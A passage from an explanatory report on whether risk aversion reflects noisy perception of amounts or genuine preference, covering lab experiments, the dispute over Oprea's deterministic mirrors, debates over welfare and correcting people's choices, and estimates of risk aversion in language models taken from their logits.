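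Participants behaved much like this. When the prize came first, their required premium was 0.95 at the smallest stakes and 1.47 at the largest. The 95% interval for the 0.95 figure runs from about 0.82 to 1.14, so it doesn't establish that people were risk seeking. But the premium differed between the two orders at every stake size, which a fixed utility function cannot explain, because the options are the same in either order.

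In a version with numerals and 58 participants, people were more cautious when the prize came first, especially at large stakes. This fits shrinkage better than a preference account in which people treat the first option as a reference point. Under that account, a sure amount seen first might make losing the gamble feel like a loss, so people should be most cautious when the sure amount comes first. However, only 10 of the 58 participants clearly had more noise for the first amount, and 5 clearly had more for the second, so memory noise has firm support in only a minority of individuals.

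De Hollander and colleagues also allowed each person separate priors for prizes and sure amounts. In the scanner experiment, 13 of the 30 participants expected prizes to be larger on average than sure amounts. Khaw and colleagues' explanation of their results requires people to ignore this difference, but some people seem to learn it.

The researchers also used the scans to compare choices that the same person made with the same first amount and order. When the brain signal for the first amount was noisier than usual, people chose less consistently, and their 50% points were further from risk neutrality. The researchers express each 50% point as the chance of winning that would give a risk-neutral person the same 50% point, so here 55% means risk neutral. On average, the 50% points were 18.5 percentage points away from 55% on noisy trials and 16.7 away on the others.

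This 1.8-point difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small and may be partly an artefact. A flatter choice curve makes the 50% point harder to locate, and errors in either direction tend to increase its measured distance from 55%. The fitted prior for sure amounts also unexpectedly became wider on noisy trials, although a prior is supposed to be in place before the person sees anything.

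Testing whether the parietal cortex influences choices requires interfering with it. *Risk preferences causally rely on parietal magnitude representations* used magnetic pulses to disrupt the number-sensitive region on the right side in 35 people. Their brain signals then carried less information about the amounts, and their choices became noisier, as expected. But they also took more risks, whereas equal extra noise on both amounts would make people more cautious. The paper's model attributes this result to extra noise that particularly affected small amounts and made them seem larger. Another experiment with the same type of stimulation instead made people more cautious. Disrupting this region can evidently change how people choose, but researchers cannot yet reliably predict the direction of the change.

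### Making the amounts harder to perceive

The 2023 experiment also varied perceptual noise by having each person make similar choices with amounts shown as coins and as numerals. Perception of the amounts should be noisier with coins. This should raise the risk premium if people's caution comes from shrinkage towards an unchanged prior, but not if it comes from a fixed utility function.

| | Coins | Numerals |
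|---|---|---|
| Encoding noise ν, from the slope of the choice curve | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Spread of the prior σ, from the fitted model | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Prize at the 50% point, as a multiple of the sure amount | 2.46 | 2.24 |
| Required premium | 1.35 | 1.23 |

The premium was higher with coins, and the fitted priors did not clearly differ. Because the amounts, the odds and the participants were the same, this is among the most direct evidence that imprecise perception causes some of people's caution. The sure payment was also a cloud of coins, so a dislike of betting on amounts that people cannot read exactly should have made both options less attractive. That dislike would raise the premium only if it were stronger for a gamble than for a sure payment.

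Another way to add noise is to give people a second task while they choose. Khaw and colleagues cite an experiment by Gerhardt and colleagues (2016) in which this cognitive load made people more risk averse. They argue that people need working memory to represent amounts precisely, so a second task makes the representation noisier. But load could also make people guess more often, and Andersson and colleagues showed with their two price lists that guessing can look like risk aversion or risk seeking, depending on the questions. To attribute the effect to shrinkage, an experimenter would need to repeat the choices, find the 50% point with and without load, and check that it moves as the curve flattens.

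Load may also act after people have perceived the amounts. In a study by Drugowitsch and colleagues (2016), cited by Khaw and colleagues, people averaged two series of images and compared the results. Most of the randomness in their answers arose while they combined the images, rather than when they first saw them or when they responded. In choices between gambles, a second task might make it harder to combine probabilities with amounts, even if people perceived each number as clearly as before.

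Time pressure should have a similar effect to load, but Netzer and colleagues cite two experiments with conflicting results. The evidence from coins and numerals is more useful than that from load or time pressure because it includes the slope of the choice curve as well as the premium.

### Taking the risk away

A preference about risk cannot affect a choice that involves no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, used this to test whether familiar patterns in how people value lotteries come from preferences. Participants priced sets of 100 boxes containing money. In a lottery, the computer opens one box at random and pays what is inside. In a "deterministic mirror", it opens every box and pays the average. If 90 boxes contain $25 and 10 are empty, the lottery is a 90% chance of $25, while the mirror pays $22.50 for certain. Anyone who prices the mirror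 below $22.50 is making a mistake, regardless of their attitude to risk.

In the main experiment, 184 online participants priced 12 lotteries and their mirrors by choosing between each one and a list of sure amounts. Eight of the lotteries offered a 10%, 25%, 75% or 90% chance of gaining or losing $25. Prices for these eight showed the usual fourfold pattern, and prices for their mirrors were nearly the same. On average, the pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors. The difference between lottery and mirror prices was statistically significant for only one of the eight, the 75% chance of a gain.

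Loss aversion appeared in the mirrors too. In one task, half of the boxes cost the participant $10 and the other half paid X dollars. The mirror pays (X − 10)/2 for certain, so it is worth accepting whenever X exceeds $10. People nevertheless required X to be considerably higher, as if they gave losses extra weight. On average, this effect was about 80% as strong as in the lotteries.

People who deviated most from expected value in the lotteries also tended to deviate most in the mirrors (a correlation of 0.62). Oprea classified 59% of participants as showing the pattern at least as strongly in mirrors as in lotteries. Another 22% showed it in both but more strongly in lotteries, and only 14% showed it in lotteries alone, as would be expected if it came purely from risk preferences.

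Noisy perception predicts that people will price mirrors and lotteries alike. An agent that wants only money values each one by multiplying its estimate of the probability or share by its estimate of the prize, so the same noise leads to the same price. Oprea attributes the pattern more broadly to complexity: combining many payments into one value is difficult or takes effort, so people take shortcuts. The mirror removes the risk but does not show whether the mistake comes from perceiving the numbers or from combining them.

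The prices also depended heavily on how people were asked. When Oprea had people state a price directly instead of using the lists, answers changed about four times as much as when the risk was removed. The change was nearly the same for lotteries and mirrors. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that either kind of price reflects a fixed preference.

The 97% measures the strength of the whole fourfold pattern, which includes risk seeking as well as risk aversion, so it is not the share of risk aversion that is a mistake. A general dislike of risk would strengthen the risk-averse half of the pattern and weaken the risk-seeking half, so its effects could largely cancel out in the average.

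### The dispute over what participants understood

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* that many participants did not understand the task. Participants who mistook the mirrors for lotteries would be expected to price the two similarly. Before pricing anything, participants answered four multiple-choice questions about how a lottery pays and four about how a mirror pays. Three quarters made at least one mistake. The rest mostly priced the mirrors at expected value but still showed the fourfold pattern when pricing the lotteries.

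Simonsohn presents further evidence on the research-methods blog Data Colada. In Oprea's experiments, 21% of participants gave incoherent prices, such as paying more for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. The rate was 12.4% even among Oprea's participants who made no mistakes on the questions.

Simonsohn also points out that careless answers alone can produce the fourfold pattern. Suppose that 80% of people price a mirror correctly and the other 20% pick a price at random between $0 and $25. The average price is then $4.50 for the mirror worth $2.50 and $20.50 for the mirror worth $22.50. These averages show the overpricing and underpricing that prospect theory describes, even though the median prices are correct.

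Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replies that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among people who made no mistakes on the questions, average mirror prices still deviated from expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts in every task. Individuals' deviations in mirrors and lotteries were also about as strongly correlated as in the full sample. Overall, about three quarters of the deviations were in the predicted direction.

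In the example above, the average makes it look as if people are generally biased although most make no mistake, and the median does not reflect the mistakes of a substantial minority. Random answers could explain the direction of the deviations, because a random price between $0 and $25 is too high nine times out of ten when the right answer is $2.50, and three times out of four when it is $6.25. Carelessness could also create the correlation, because someone who answers carelessly about mirrors is likely to do the same about lotteries.

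Oprea's defence of the participants' understanding is stronger. The questions were meant to teach the payment rules, and participants had to correct each mistake before continuing. Mistakes about mirrors fell by more than half between the first question and the last. Only 10% of participants consistently gave answers that fit mistaking a mirror for a lottery. People who made more mistakes also showed a stronger pattern in both mirrors and lotteries, as one would expect if the mistakes reflected low effort. If people had simply confused mirrors with lotteries, the mistakes should have predicted their mirror prices but not their lottery prices.

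Oprea counts low effort as part of the explanation, since a complex task may lead people to save effort. The two sides therefore agree that many answers were careless, but disagree about whether earlier experiments had the same problem. Simonsohn argues that Oprea's unusually confusing instructions caused most of the carelessness. Oprea replies that the mirrors were meant to test only whether people's mistakes about lotteries take the form that prospect theory describes, not how often people make them. In *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, Oprea adds that the 2024 paper does not reject prospect theory as a description of behaviour.

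Direct choices avoid the problem of random prices, because choosing at random between two options moves each share towards 50% and cannot create a reversal. In an experiment of this kind by George Wu, described by Data Colada, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when they faced lotteries, but showed no such difference with mirrors. Only about half chose the 10% lottery, so the results did not fully match prospect theory. Oprea, however, cites a 2023 experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which direct choices between mirrors were nearly identical to those between lotteries.

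Clearer instructions also change the result. When other researchers repeated Oprea's experiment with spoken instructions, people priced the mirrors at expected value on average but still showed the fourfold pattern and loss aversion with the lotteries. Prices for mirrors and lotteries differed less without the spoken instructions. So at least some of the resemblance in the original data came from how the task was explained.

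However, a gap between lotteries and mirrors can reflect mistakes as well as preference. Someone who understands that a mirror pays the average only has to calculate that average. With a lottery, the same person can know the average and still have to decide how much the chance is worth, and may make mistakes in doing so. Oprea therefore treats the mistakes in mirrors as a lower bound on those in lotteries. That holds only if people understand both tasks equally well, because misunderstanding the mirrors adds mistakes that do not occur in lotteries.

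### Raising the stakes

Holt and Laury found that people became more cautious as real payoffs rose but hardly changed their choices when the payoffs were hypothetical. The simplest model of noisy amounts, in which only ratios matter, does not predict this pattern. At 90 times the original stakes, the safe option in their price list pays $180 or $144, and the risky one pays $346.50 or $9.

The difference between real and hypothetical payoffs is harder to explain by perception than the rise itself. $346.50 is equally easy to read in either case. If real money affects perception at all, it should make people pay closer attention, which would reduce the noise and bring them closer to risk neutrality. Instead they became more cautious, which suggests that they really did not want to risk ending up with $9. People may have doubted that a laboratory would pay so much, and this doubt could have acted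 like a prior that favours smaller amounts. It is less clear why they would doubt a large prize more than a large safe payment from the same laboratory.

Diminishing marginal utility of wealth predicts the rise in safe choices at higher stakes but brings back Rabin's problem. An agent with exponential utility that makes six safe choices out of ten at 90 times the original stakes makes four at the original stakes, the same as a risk-neutral agent, so its utility function cannot explain any caution over a few dollars. The agent must also refuse every coin flip on which it could lose $210, however large the prize. A power function over the winnings from each bet avoids this absurdity but, like the simplest noisy-perception model, predicts no change in choices when all payoffs are multiplied by the same factor.

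A utility function over winnings can fit the rise if its curvature, relative to the stakes, increases as the amounts grow. A combination of perception and utility could also explain it, if perception accounts for caution over a few dollars and utility becomes important over hundreds. Khaw and colleagues found an almost constant premium with sure amounts between $5.55 and $31.40, a range in which a utility function over wealth would be nearly straight. Their results are therefore compatible with Holt and Laury's.

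Caution can rise with the stakes even when utility is not concave. In the dot experiment with francs, the premium rose steeply between 5 and 28 francs when the prize came first, and the fitted model explains this without a utility curve. Noisy perception also explained rising caution without a utility curve among the bidders studied by Khaw and colleagues. To attribute a rise to utility, an experimenter has to keep the precision and the prior the same at every stake size, or compare real with hypothetical payoffs as Holt and Laury did.

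### How much of the caution comes from perception

Coins and numerals provide two noise levels, which allow a rough estimate of how much caution would remain if people perceived the amounts perfectly. As the previous section showed, an agent with utility x^k that shrinks noisy amounts requires a premium of (1/p)^(q − 1), where q rises linearly with ν². The 50% points in the table give q = 1.51 for coins (ν² = 0.066) and q = 1.35 for numerals (ν² = 0.039). Extending the line to zero noise gives q = 1.11 and a premium of 1.07.

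On this calculation, which is new to this report, people would still demand 7% more than a fair bet if they perceived the amounts perfectly. With numerals they demanded 23% more, so perception would account for about 70% of their caution. But this estimate depends heavily on how the 50% points are calculated. If we instead use the average slope and intercept of the fitted choice curves, the points are 2.39 for coins and 2.30 for numerals. People would then demand 19% more than a fair bet with perfect perception, compared with 27% more with numerals, and the share due to perception falls to about a quarter.

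The calculation also attributes all the randomness in people's choices to encoding noise. If some of it is response noise, the true encoding noise is lower in both formats, so the line would not have to extend as far to reach zero encoding noise, and more of the premium would be attributed to preference. A third format with a different amount of encoding noise would help measure the response noise, provided people kept the same prior.

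Oprea's mirrors cannot narrow this range, because how much of the pattern survives depends on the instructions and on whether one uses averages or medians. Responses to the mirrors also include mistakes in combining numbers, which are neither noisy perception nor a preference. The correlations between number sense and risk attitudes concern differences between people, so even a perfect correlation would not show how much caution everyone shares or where that shared caution comes from.

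The evidence supports the idea that perception contributes to caution over small stakes, but it could plausibly account for anywhere from a small part of the risk premium to most of it. The evidence does not support applying even the higher estimate to large stakes, where real money made people more cautious but the same amount of hypothetical money did not.

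## What should count as the agent's utility

Even if a researcher knew exactly how an agent perceives gambles, two functions could still be called its utility function. The first summarises the choices the agent makes, including the effects of noise. The second describes what it would choose if it perceived every amount and probability exactly. For the risk-neutral agent A, whose choices match those of an agent with concave utility, the first function is x^0.932 and the second is a straight line.

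### Utility as a summary of choice

Paul Samuelson began the revealed-preference approach in 1938 to free the theory of consumer behaviour from feelings that nobody could observe. In 2008, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict version, in which maximising utility and choosing are the same thing. On this view, a utility function only summarises an agent's choices, and if two agents always make the same choices, it makes no sense to ask which of them is really risk averse.

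The main argument for this view is that economists' data consist of choices. Noahpinion (2015), an economics blog, quotes Gul and Pesendorfer as writing that such data show at best what an agent wants in a particular situation. Gul and Pesendorfer accept that psychology can inspire economic models, but not that it can refute them or define welfare. On their view, a brain scan that showed noisy signals for numbers would not be evidence against a concave utility function.

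Ke (2018) describes a similar ambiguity in models that add a random term to each option's utility. If the random term is a mistake, the option's true utility is the fixed part alone. If it is a passing change in taste, the true utility includes the random term too. Both interpretations seem to imply the same choices.

The strict view also protects people from experts who would overrule their choices, since an economist who can appeal to a hidden utility function can declare almost any choice a mistake.

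A utility function that only summarizes choices is less useful when those choices depend on how the options look. In García and colleagues' experiment, people demanded a larger prize when the amounts appeared as coins than when they appeared as numerals. No single utility function for money fits both formats, and fitting a separate function to each would not predict choices in a third. A model of perception can predict those choices, and further choice data can test the prediction, so even an economist who accepts only choice data may have reason to use such a model.

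People also seem to have preferences they never get to act on. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives the example of someone's preferences about what to do if he became emperor of Rome.

### Choices as fallible evidence of a goal

Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, point out that economists have traditionally inferred well-being from choices by assuming that people are completely rational. They instead propose modeling people's mistakes and inferring their goals at the same time.

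*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) gives an example of how a model of someone's mistake can reveal what he wants. A man sees six heads in a row and then chooses to get blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails in a row, he chooses the reverse. If he believes in the gambler's fallacy, that a run of one result makes the other more likely, he is choosing to get blueberries on the result he thinks more likely, so he must prefer them to huckleberries.

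To apply this approach to noisy perception, a researcher would measure an agent's shrinkage in tasks with right answers, then work out what the agent would choose without the noise. Khaw and colleagues place their own theory in this family. They argue that people often fail to choose what best serves their own objectives, and that people can appear risk averse without any "true risk aversion". They also warn that an experimenter cannot find noise-free preferences by taking the most common response, because shrinkage affects that response too.

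Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, want a standard that never overrules choice. Roughly, they rank one option above another only if the agent never chooses the second when the first is available. This standard ranks few options for a noisy agent. For example, Agent A chooses a 50% chance of 10 cents over a certain 5 cents 31% of the time, so neither option ranks above the other.

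Bernheim and Rangel also suggest discarding choices made when something impaired the agent's attention or ability to process information. That might justify ignoring people's choices between clouds of coins and keeping those between numerals. But no display, including numerals, removes perceptual noise completely. To find out what people would choose without noise, a researcher has to extrapolate with a model, which requires stronger assumptions than Bernheim and Rangel wanted to make.

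### Doubts about an inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to trying to uncover someone's real preferences by removing their mistakes. They argue that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that no psychological theory explains how this inner agent would form its preferences.

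They imagine a man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They then give him unlimited attention, memory, reasoning power and self-control. He now knows everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasure of cake, but this knowledge doesn't have to settle how much each matters to him. He may still follow the display without making an error in reasoning, so removing his limitations need not reveal a stable preference.

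Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to choose the cheapest even though they want to pay less. Here the prices give an objective ranking of the options. Oprea's deterministic mirrors also have an objective ranking, since a set of boxes that pays $22.50 for certain is worth more than $20 to anyone who wants money. A lottery with an average payment of $22.50 has no such ranking against a sure $20. Correcting an agent's mistake about the size of the prize does not settle how much risk it should accept.

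They also distinguish between behaving as if one held a false belief and actually holding it. Someone who has just read that an outcome has a 1% probability will say so, even if their choices give it more weight. Infante and colleagues conclude that the extra weight has not been shown to be an error. On the noisy-perception account, it could still be one, because people who can repeat a number exactly decide using only an approximate sense of it. But this reply works only if the model describes what happens in people's heads, which a good fit to their choices cannot establish. Evidence from outside the original choices therefore matters, such as Enke and Graeber's finding that people weight a 10% chance more heavily when it appears as an arithmetic problem.

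*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the search for corrected preferences without assuming an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. Agent A wants as much money as possible on average but refuses better-than-fair bets. These attitudes conflict, so there is something to correct. Joe's attitudes may fit together in more than one way, in which case correcting them has no unique result.

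### Caution as a value

Another objection to correcting people's choices is that an agent with perfect perception may still have good reason to avoid risk. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* compares two people who both prefer a sure $50 to an even chance of $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first but would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory has to give both a concave utility function, which is wrong for Bob if utility means how strongly a person wants each amount.

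Buchak adds a risk function r, which measures how much weight a person gives to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. For a gamble that pays a better outcome y with probability p and otherwise a worse outcome x, the value is

u(x) + r(p) × [u(y) − u(x)].

When r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. When r is convex, such as r(p) = p², the person gives extra weight to the worst outcome. If Bob has this risk function and values money linearly, a 50% chance of $100 is worth $25 to him, because r(0.5) = 0.25.

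This is also the certainty equivalent of an agent with utility √x. A risk-neutral agent that perceives amounts on a logarithmic scale, with noise as large as the spread of its prior (ν = σ), picks $25 over this gamble half the time. All three agents have the same 50% point, p²X, for any gamble that pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing. The table shows two changes that distinguish them.

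| Agent | Even chance of $100 or nothing | Same gamble, perceived perfectly | Even chance of $100 or $200, perceived perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility √x | $25 | $25 | $146 |
| Risk function p², values money evenly | $25 | $25 | $125 |
| Wants expected money, ν = σ | $25 | $50 | $150 |

Giving the agents perfect perception changes only the noisy agent's valuation. Adding $100 to both outcomes then distinguishes the other two. The agent with utility √x becomes less risk-averse, because √x is closer to a straight line over larger amounts, but Bob still gives the possible extra $100 only a quarter of its value.

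A risk function also avoids Rabin's problem. If Bob's r(½) were 0.47, he would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, but he would accept an even chance of losing $880 or gaining anything over about $992. His caution comes from the weight he gives to the worse outcome, so it does not grow with the stakes.

Buchak argues that this caution can be rational. Knowing how much Bob wants each outcome and how likely it is does not settle whether he should secure a decent minimum or pursue a larger prize. In Buchak's account, the risk function is a policy for pursuing several aims that cannot all be met, not a belief or a desire. Bob does not think bad outcomes are more likely than they are. "Correcting" his choices to maximise expected money would remove part of how he has decided to pursue his ends.

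Easwaran (2026) notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that Buchak's formula is identical to one John Quiggin published in 1982 to describe behaviour. The same weights can therefore describe either a distortion or a reasonable policy, and we can't tell which from the formula.

The statistician Leonard Savage's response to a puzzle by Maurice Allais illustrates the disagreement. Savage at first preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory rules out this pair of preferences. Savage rewrote the choices as draws from 100 numbered tickets, saw that in each choice 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he picked, and reversed his second preference. He described this as correcting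 an error.

Buchak's theory permits both of Savage's original preferences, because someone may care about a guarantee that only the first choice offers. Infante and colleagues argue that Savage's reflection does not show that he had held his final preferences all along, since he could also have satisfied his axioms by changing his first preference.

Critics of Buchak reply that the agent's preferences should follow its best estimates of how good each option is. M-Phi's *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) raises this worry about any departure from expected utility. Another way to accommodate Bob is to redescribe the outcomes, so that getting nothing after giving up a sure $50 counts as worse than simply getting nothing. His caution is then part of the utility function again, but it is still something he cares about, not a mistake.

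On the corrective view, an analyst should remove noise without imposing risk neutrality. If the estimates from García and colleagues' data are right, people would still demand a risk premium at zero noise. The correction should preserve that premium, whether it comes from concave utility or from a risk function like Bob's.

### A donor who discounts rough estimates

In the cases so far, the agent is shown exact numbers and perceives them with noise, but the evidence itself can also be noisy. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), a blog post by the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, argues that donors should shrink rough estimates of how much good a charity does. Karnofsky uses the same shrinkage formula as for noisy perception, with the estimate's error variance in place of ν².

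Suppose a donor thinks that charities do 1 unit of good per dollar on average, with a variance of 1. One charity has an estimate of 10 with an error variance of 1, and another has an estimate of 1,000 with an error variance of 10,000. The shrinkage weight β is 1/2 for the first charity and 1/10,001 for the second, so the adjusted estimates are

(10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 and 1 + 999/10,001 ≈ 1.1.

These numbers follow from Karnofsky's formula, though the post's example uses a prior average of 0. The donor maximises expected good by giving to the first charity.

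An observer who took the estimates literally would see a donor give up 990 units for safety. If the observer treated the error variances as risk in the outcomes, exponential utility with a coefficient of 0.2 would explain the choice. The first charity would then be worth 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 9.9 units and the second 1,000 − 0.1 × 10,000 = 0. But a donor with that utility would prefer a sure 4 units to an even chance of any benefit, however large, while the real donor would gladly take an even chance of 1,000 units if the odds were well established.

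The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in a comment on the post that the dispute is about how to calculate expected value, not whether to maximise it. The adjustment also protects donors from a problem described in Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest of several is likely to be too high. For example, if three charities all do no good, and the estimates of their impact have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average.

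How far to shrink an estimate depends heavily on the prior. David Barry, another commenter, gave an example in which a charity's estimated cost of $100 per life saved is among the best 5%. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one spends about $4,500 per life saved. If they differ by a factor of 10, a typical one spends about $260 per life saved. Two donors with these priors could support different charities even though both want to save as many lives as possible.

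The shape of the prior matters even more for the estimate of 1,000. Under the assumptions above, that estimate is about ten standard deviations from the prior average, so the formula treats it as an almost impossible fluke. If the donor thought there was even a one-in-a-billion chance that some charities really do 1,000 units of good, Bayes' rule would make it nearly certain that this was one of them. Ord made a related objection, that a normal or log-normal prior is wrong for some extreme claims. Karnofsky's argument is safer when the error is as large as the claim. With an error standard deviation of 1,000, the estimate would be an ordinary fluke, and the one-in-a-billion possibility would barely change the result.

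The donor may also have a real preference for safety. Karnofsky says he trusts his intuitions in favour of well-grounded estimates more than his formal argument for them. A choice with known odds would help distinguish a preference for safety from the shrinking of rough estimates. If the choice is between a sure 5.5 units and a 50% chance of 20, the gamble is worth 10 units on average, so a donor who only shrinks rough estimates would take it. A donor with Bob's risk function would value the gamble at 5 units and choose the sure 5.5.

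An adviser who reads dollar amounts accurately can improve on agent A's choices by ignoring A's shrinkage. Ignoring the donor's shrinkage would make the choice worse, because nobody knows the charities' exact effects. The adviser would send the money to the charity with an expected benefit of 1.1 units instead of 5.5. In this case the observer is the one who is mistaken, having misread what the donor was choosing between. Infante and colleagues' doubts also have less force, because how much good a charity does is partly a matter of fact, although donors may disagree about how to compare different benefits.

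### Predicting, advising and acting for an agent

The representation view is right that the function summarising an agent's past choices, together with a model of their randomness, is enough to predict its choices in the same setting. The noise-free function alone would predict them less well. For agent A, that function is a straight line, which implies indifference to a fair gamble, but A usually refuses one.

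To predict choices in a new setting, a researcher needs to know which part of the agent stays the same. If the display becomes clearer, the researcher needs to separate noise from utility. If the worst outcome improves, as in the table's last column, the researcher also needs to distinguish a concave utility function from a risk function. For the donor, the researcher needs to know the prior and the quality of the evidence. A summary of old choices doesn't separate these factors, so even someone who thinks utility is only a convenient fiction has a practical reason to study what produced those choices.

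An adviser can show the agent the numbers more clearly and let it choose again. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested something similar in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They used payments to encourage people to say which axioms of rational choice they wanted to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When the choices conflicted with the axioms, people could reconsider. Many wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit. This is good evidence that these people regarded some of their choices as mistakes.

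A revised choice does not always reveal a preference the person already had. Savage's ticket table persuaded him to change one answer, and another presentation might have led him to change the other. Khaw and colleagues also warn that whoever designs a choice may be able to influence how much risk people take. An adviser should therefore present the gamble in several ways and accept an informed refusal. If Bob understands that the gamble pays more on average and still wants the guarantee, that is a reason to respect his caution, whereas agent A would switch to the gamble once it understood this.

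Acting for someone who cannot answer is harder. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's earlier answers to hypothetical choices, but these are inconsistent with expected utility. Under the proposal, the doctor fits prospect theory to those answers, removes the probability weighting and loss aversion, and uses the remaining utility function to choose the treatment.

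Infante and colleagues accept that a doctor might reasonably do this, which they call regularisation, to get a usable model. They object only to the claim that the result is what the patient really preferred. A doctor who believes that claim has no reason to consider what happens if the patient's caution was genuine, which a doctor using regularisation should do.

Suppose a trustee holds an even chance of $100 for someone who has always valued such gambles at $25, and a buyer offers $40 for it. If the person's caution came entirely from noise, the gamble is worth $50, and selling costs them $10. If the person is like Bob, the gamble is worth $25, and keeping it costs them $15. To minimise the expected loss, the trustee should sell if the chance that the person is like Bob exceeds 10/(10 + 15), or 40%. At an offer of $30, the threshold rises to 80%. This rule is itself neutral about risk,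 because it weighs the two possible losses by their probabilities. A trustee who shared Bob's outlook might give more weight to the larger loss.

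## Risk attitudes measured in language models

Researchers have to infer a person's values from choices, stated prices or brain scans. With an open-weight language model, whose internal parameters are public, they can also read the scores that determine each choice. Several recent studies use these scores, or many repeated choices, to estimate how risk averse language models are. Like a person, a model that turns down a risky option may be choosing as if it had a concave utility function, or it may be processing the stated numbers imperfectly.

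### Reading a score as utility

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a random draw that favours high scores picks the next token. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, turn this step into a choice experiment by describing two options and requiring the model to answer with a single token, A or B.

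Among valid answers, the model's choices follow the logit choice rule, with the logits as utilities and 1/T as λ, where T is the sampling temperature. Buchanan and Foster show that sampling an answer is equivalent to adding an independent random error, scaled by T, to each logit and picking the option with the highest total. A higher temperature therefore means more response noise. If option A's logit is 1 higher than option B's, the model picks A 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. A researcher who reads the logits directly avoids this noise and needs only one pass through the model for each question.

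The equivalence holds for any prompt, including prompts unrelated to preferences. A model asked whether A) Paris or B) Lyon is the capital of France also gives each answer a logit, but the gap between those logits reflects which answer is correct. So the mathematics alone does not show that logits measure what a model values. Any distortion in how the model processed the numbers in a prompt will also have affected the logits.

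### Twelve models choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested seven open-weight and five proprietary models, all of which answered without reasoning first. Each question offered two annual investment portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return μ, from 2% to 18%, and its standard deviation s, from 10% to 55%, which measures how widely the return varies. (In this section μ is a stated return, not a prior mean.) They assumed that the models rank portfolios by

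μ − b(s² + μ²).

This is the expected utility of an investor whose utility from a return of x per cent is x − bx². The investor is risk neutral if b is 0 and risk averse if b is positive.

Suppose one portfolio has a mean return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a second has a mean of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%. The second portfolio's mean is 6 points higher, but its s² + μ² is 908 higher (1,044 compared with 136). The two are equally good when b = 6/908, or about 0.0066. Investors choose the second portfolio if their b is lower than this and the first if it is higher.

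Buchanan and Foster estimated b for the open-weight models by relating the gap between the logits to the differences in μ and in s² + μ². They showed each pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time, so that a tendency to favour one position would cancel out. For the proprietary models, they estimated b from repeated choices. Because the index is linear in b, it avoids the flaw in standard logit models that can make a more cautious agent seem to gamble more.

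The table gives the estimates together with three of the six consistency scores, each of which has a maximum of 1.

| Model | b | Same portfolio under both labels | Transitivity | Unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.011 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
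| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.008 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.009 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.005 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

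Every estimate of b is positive. In the example, eight models would favour the 12% portfolio, three would favour the 6% portfolio, and GPT-4o is close to indifferent. These differences are large in practice. Buchanan and Foster never offered a certain return, but if we extend the formula to one, the 12% portfolio is worth a certain return of 9.1% to Qwen 3 (8B) and only about 0.1% to Ministral 3.

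The formula is only an approximation. The utility function x − bx² peaks at x = 1/(2b), so Ministral 3's fitted curve assigns less utility to any return above 44% than to a return of 44%. For the open-weight models, the formula explains 89% to 98% of the variation in the logit gaps on the questions Buchanan and Foster selected as most informative, but only 48% to 71% on randomly selected questions.

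### Are the choices consistent enough to be preferences?

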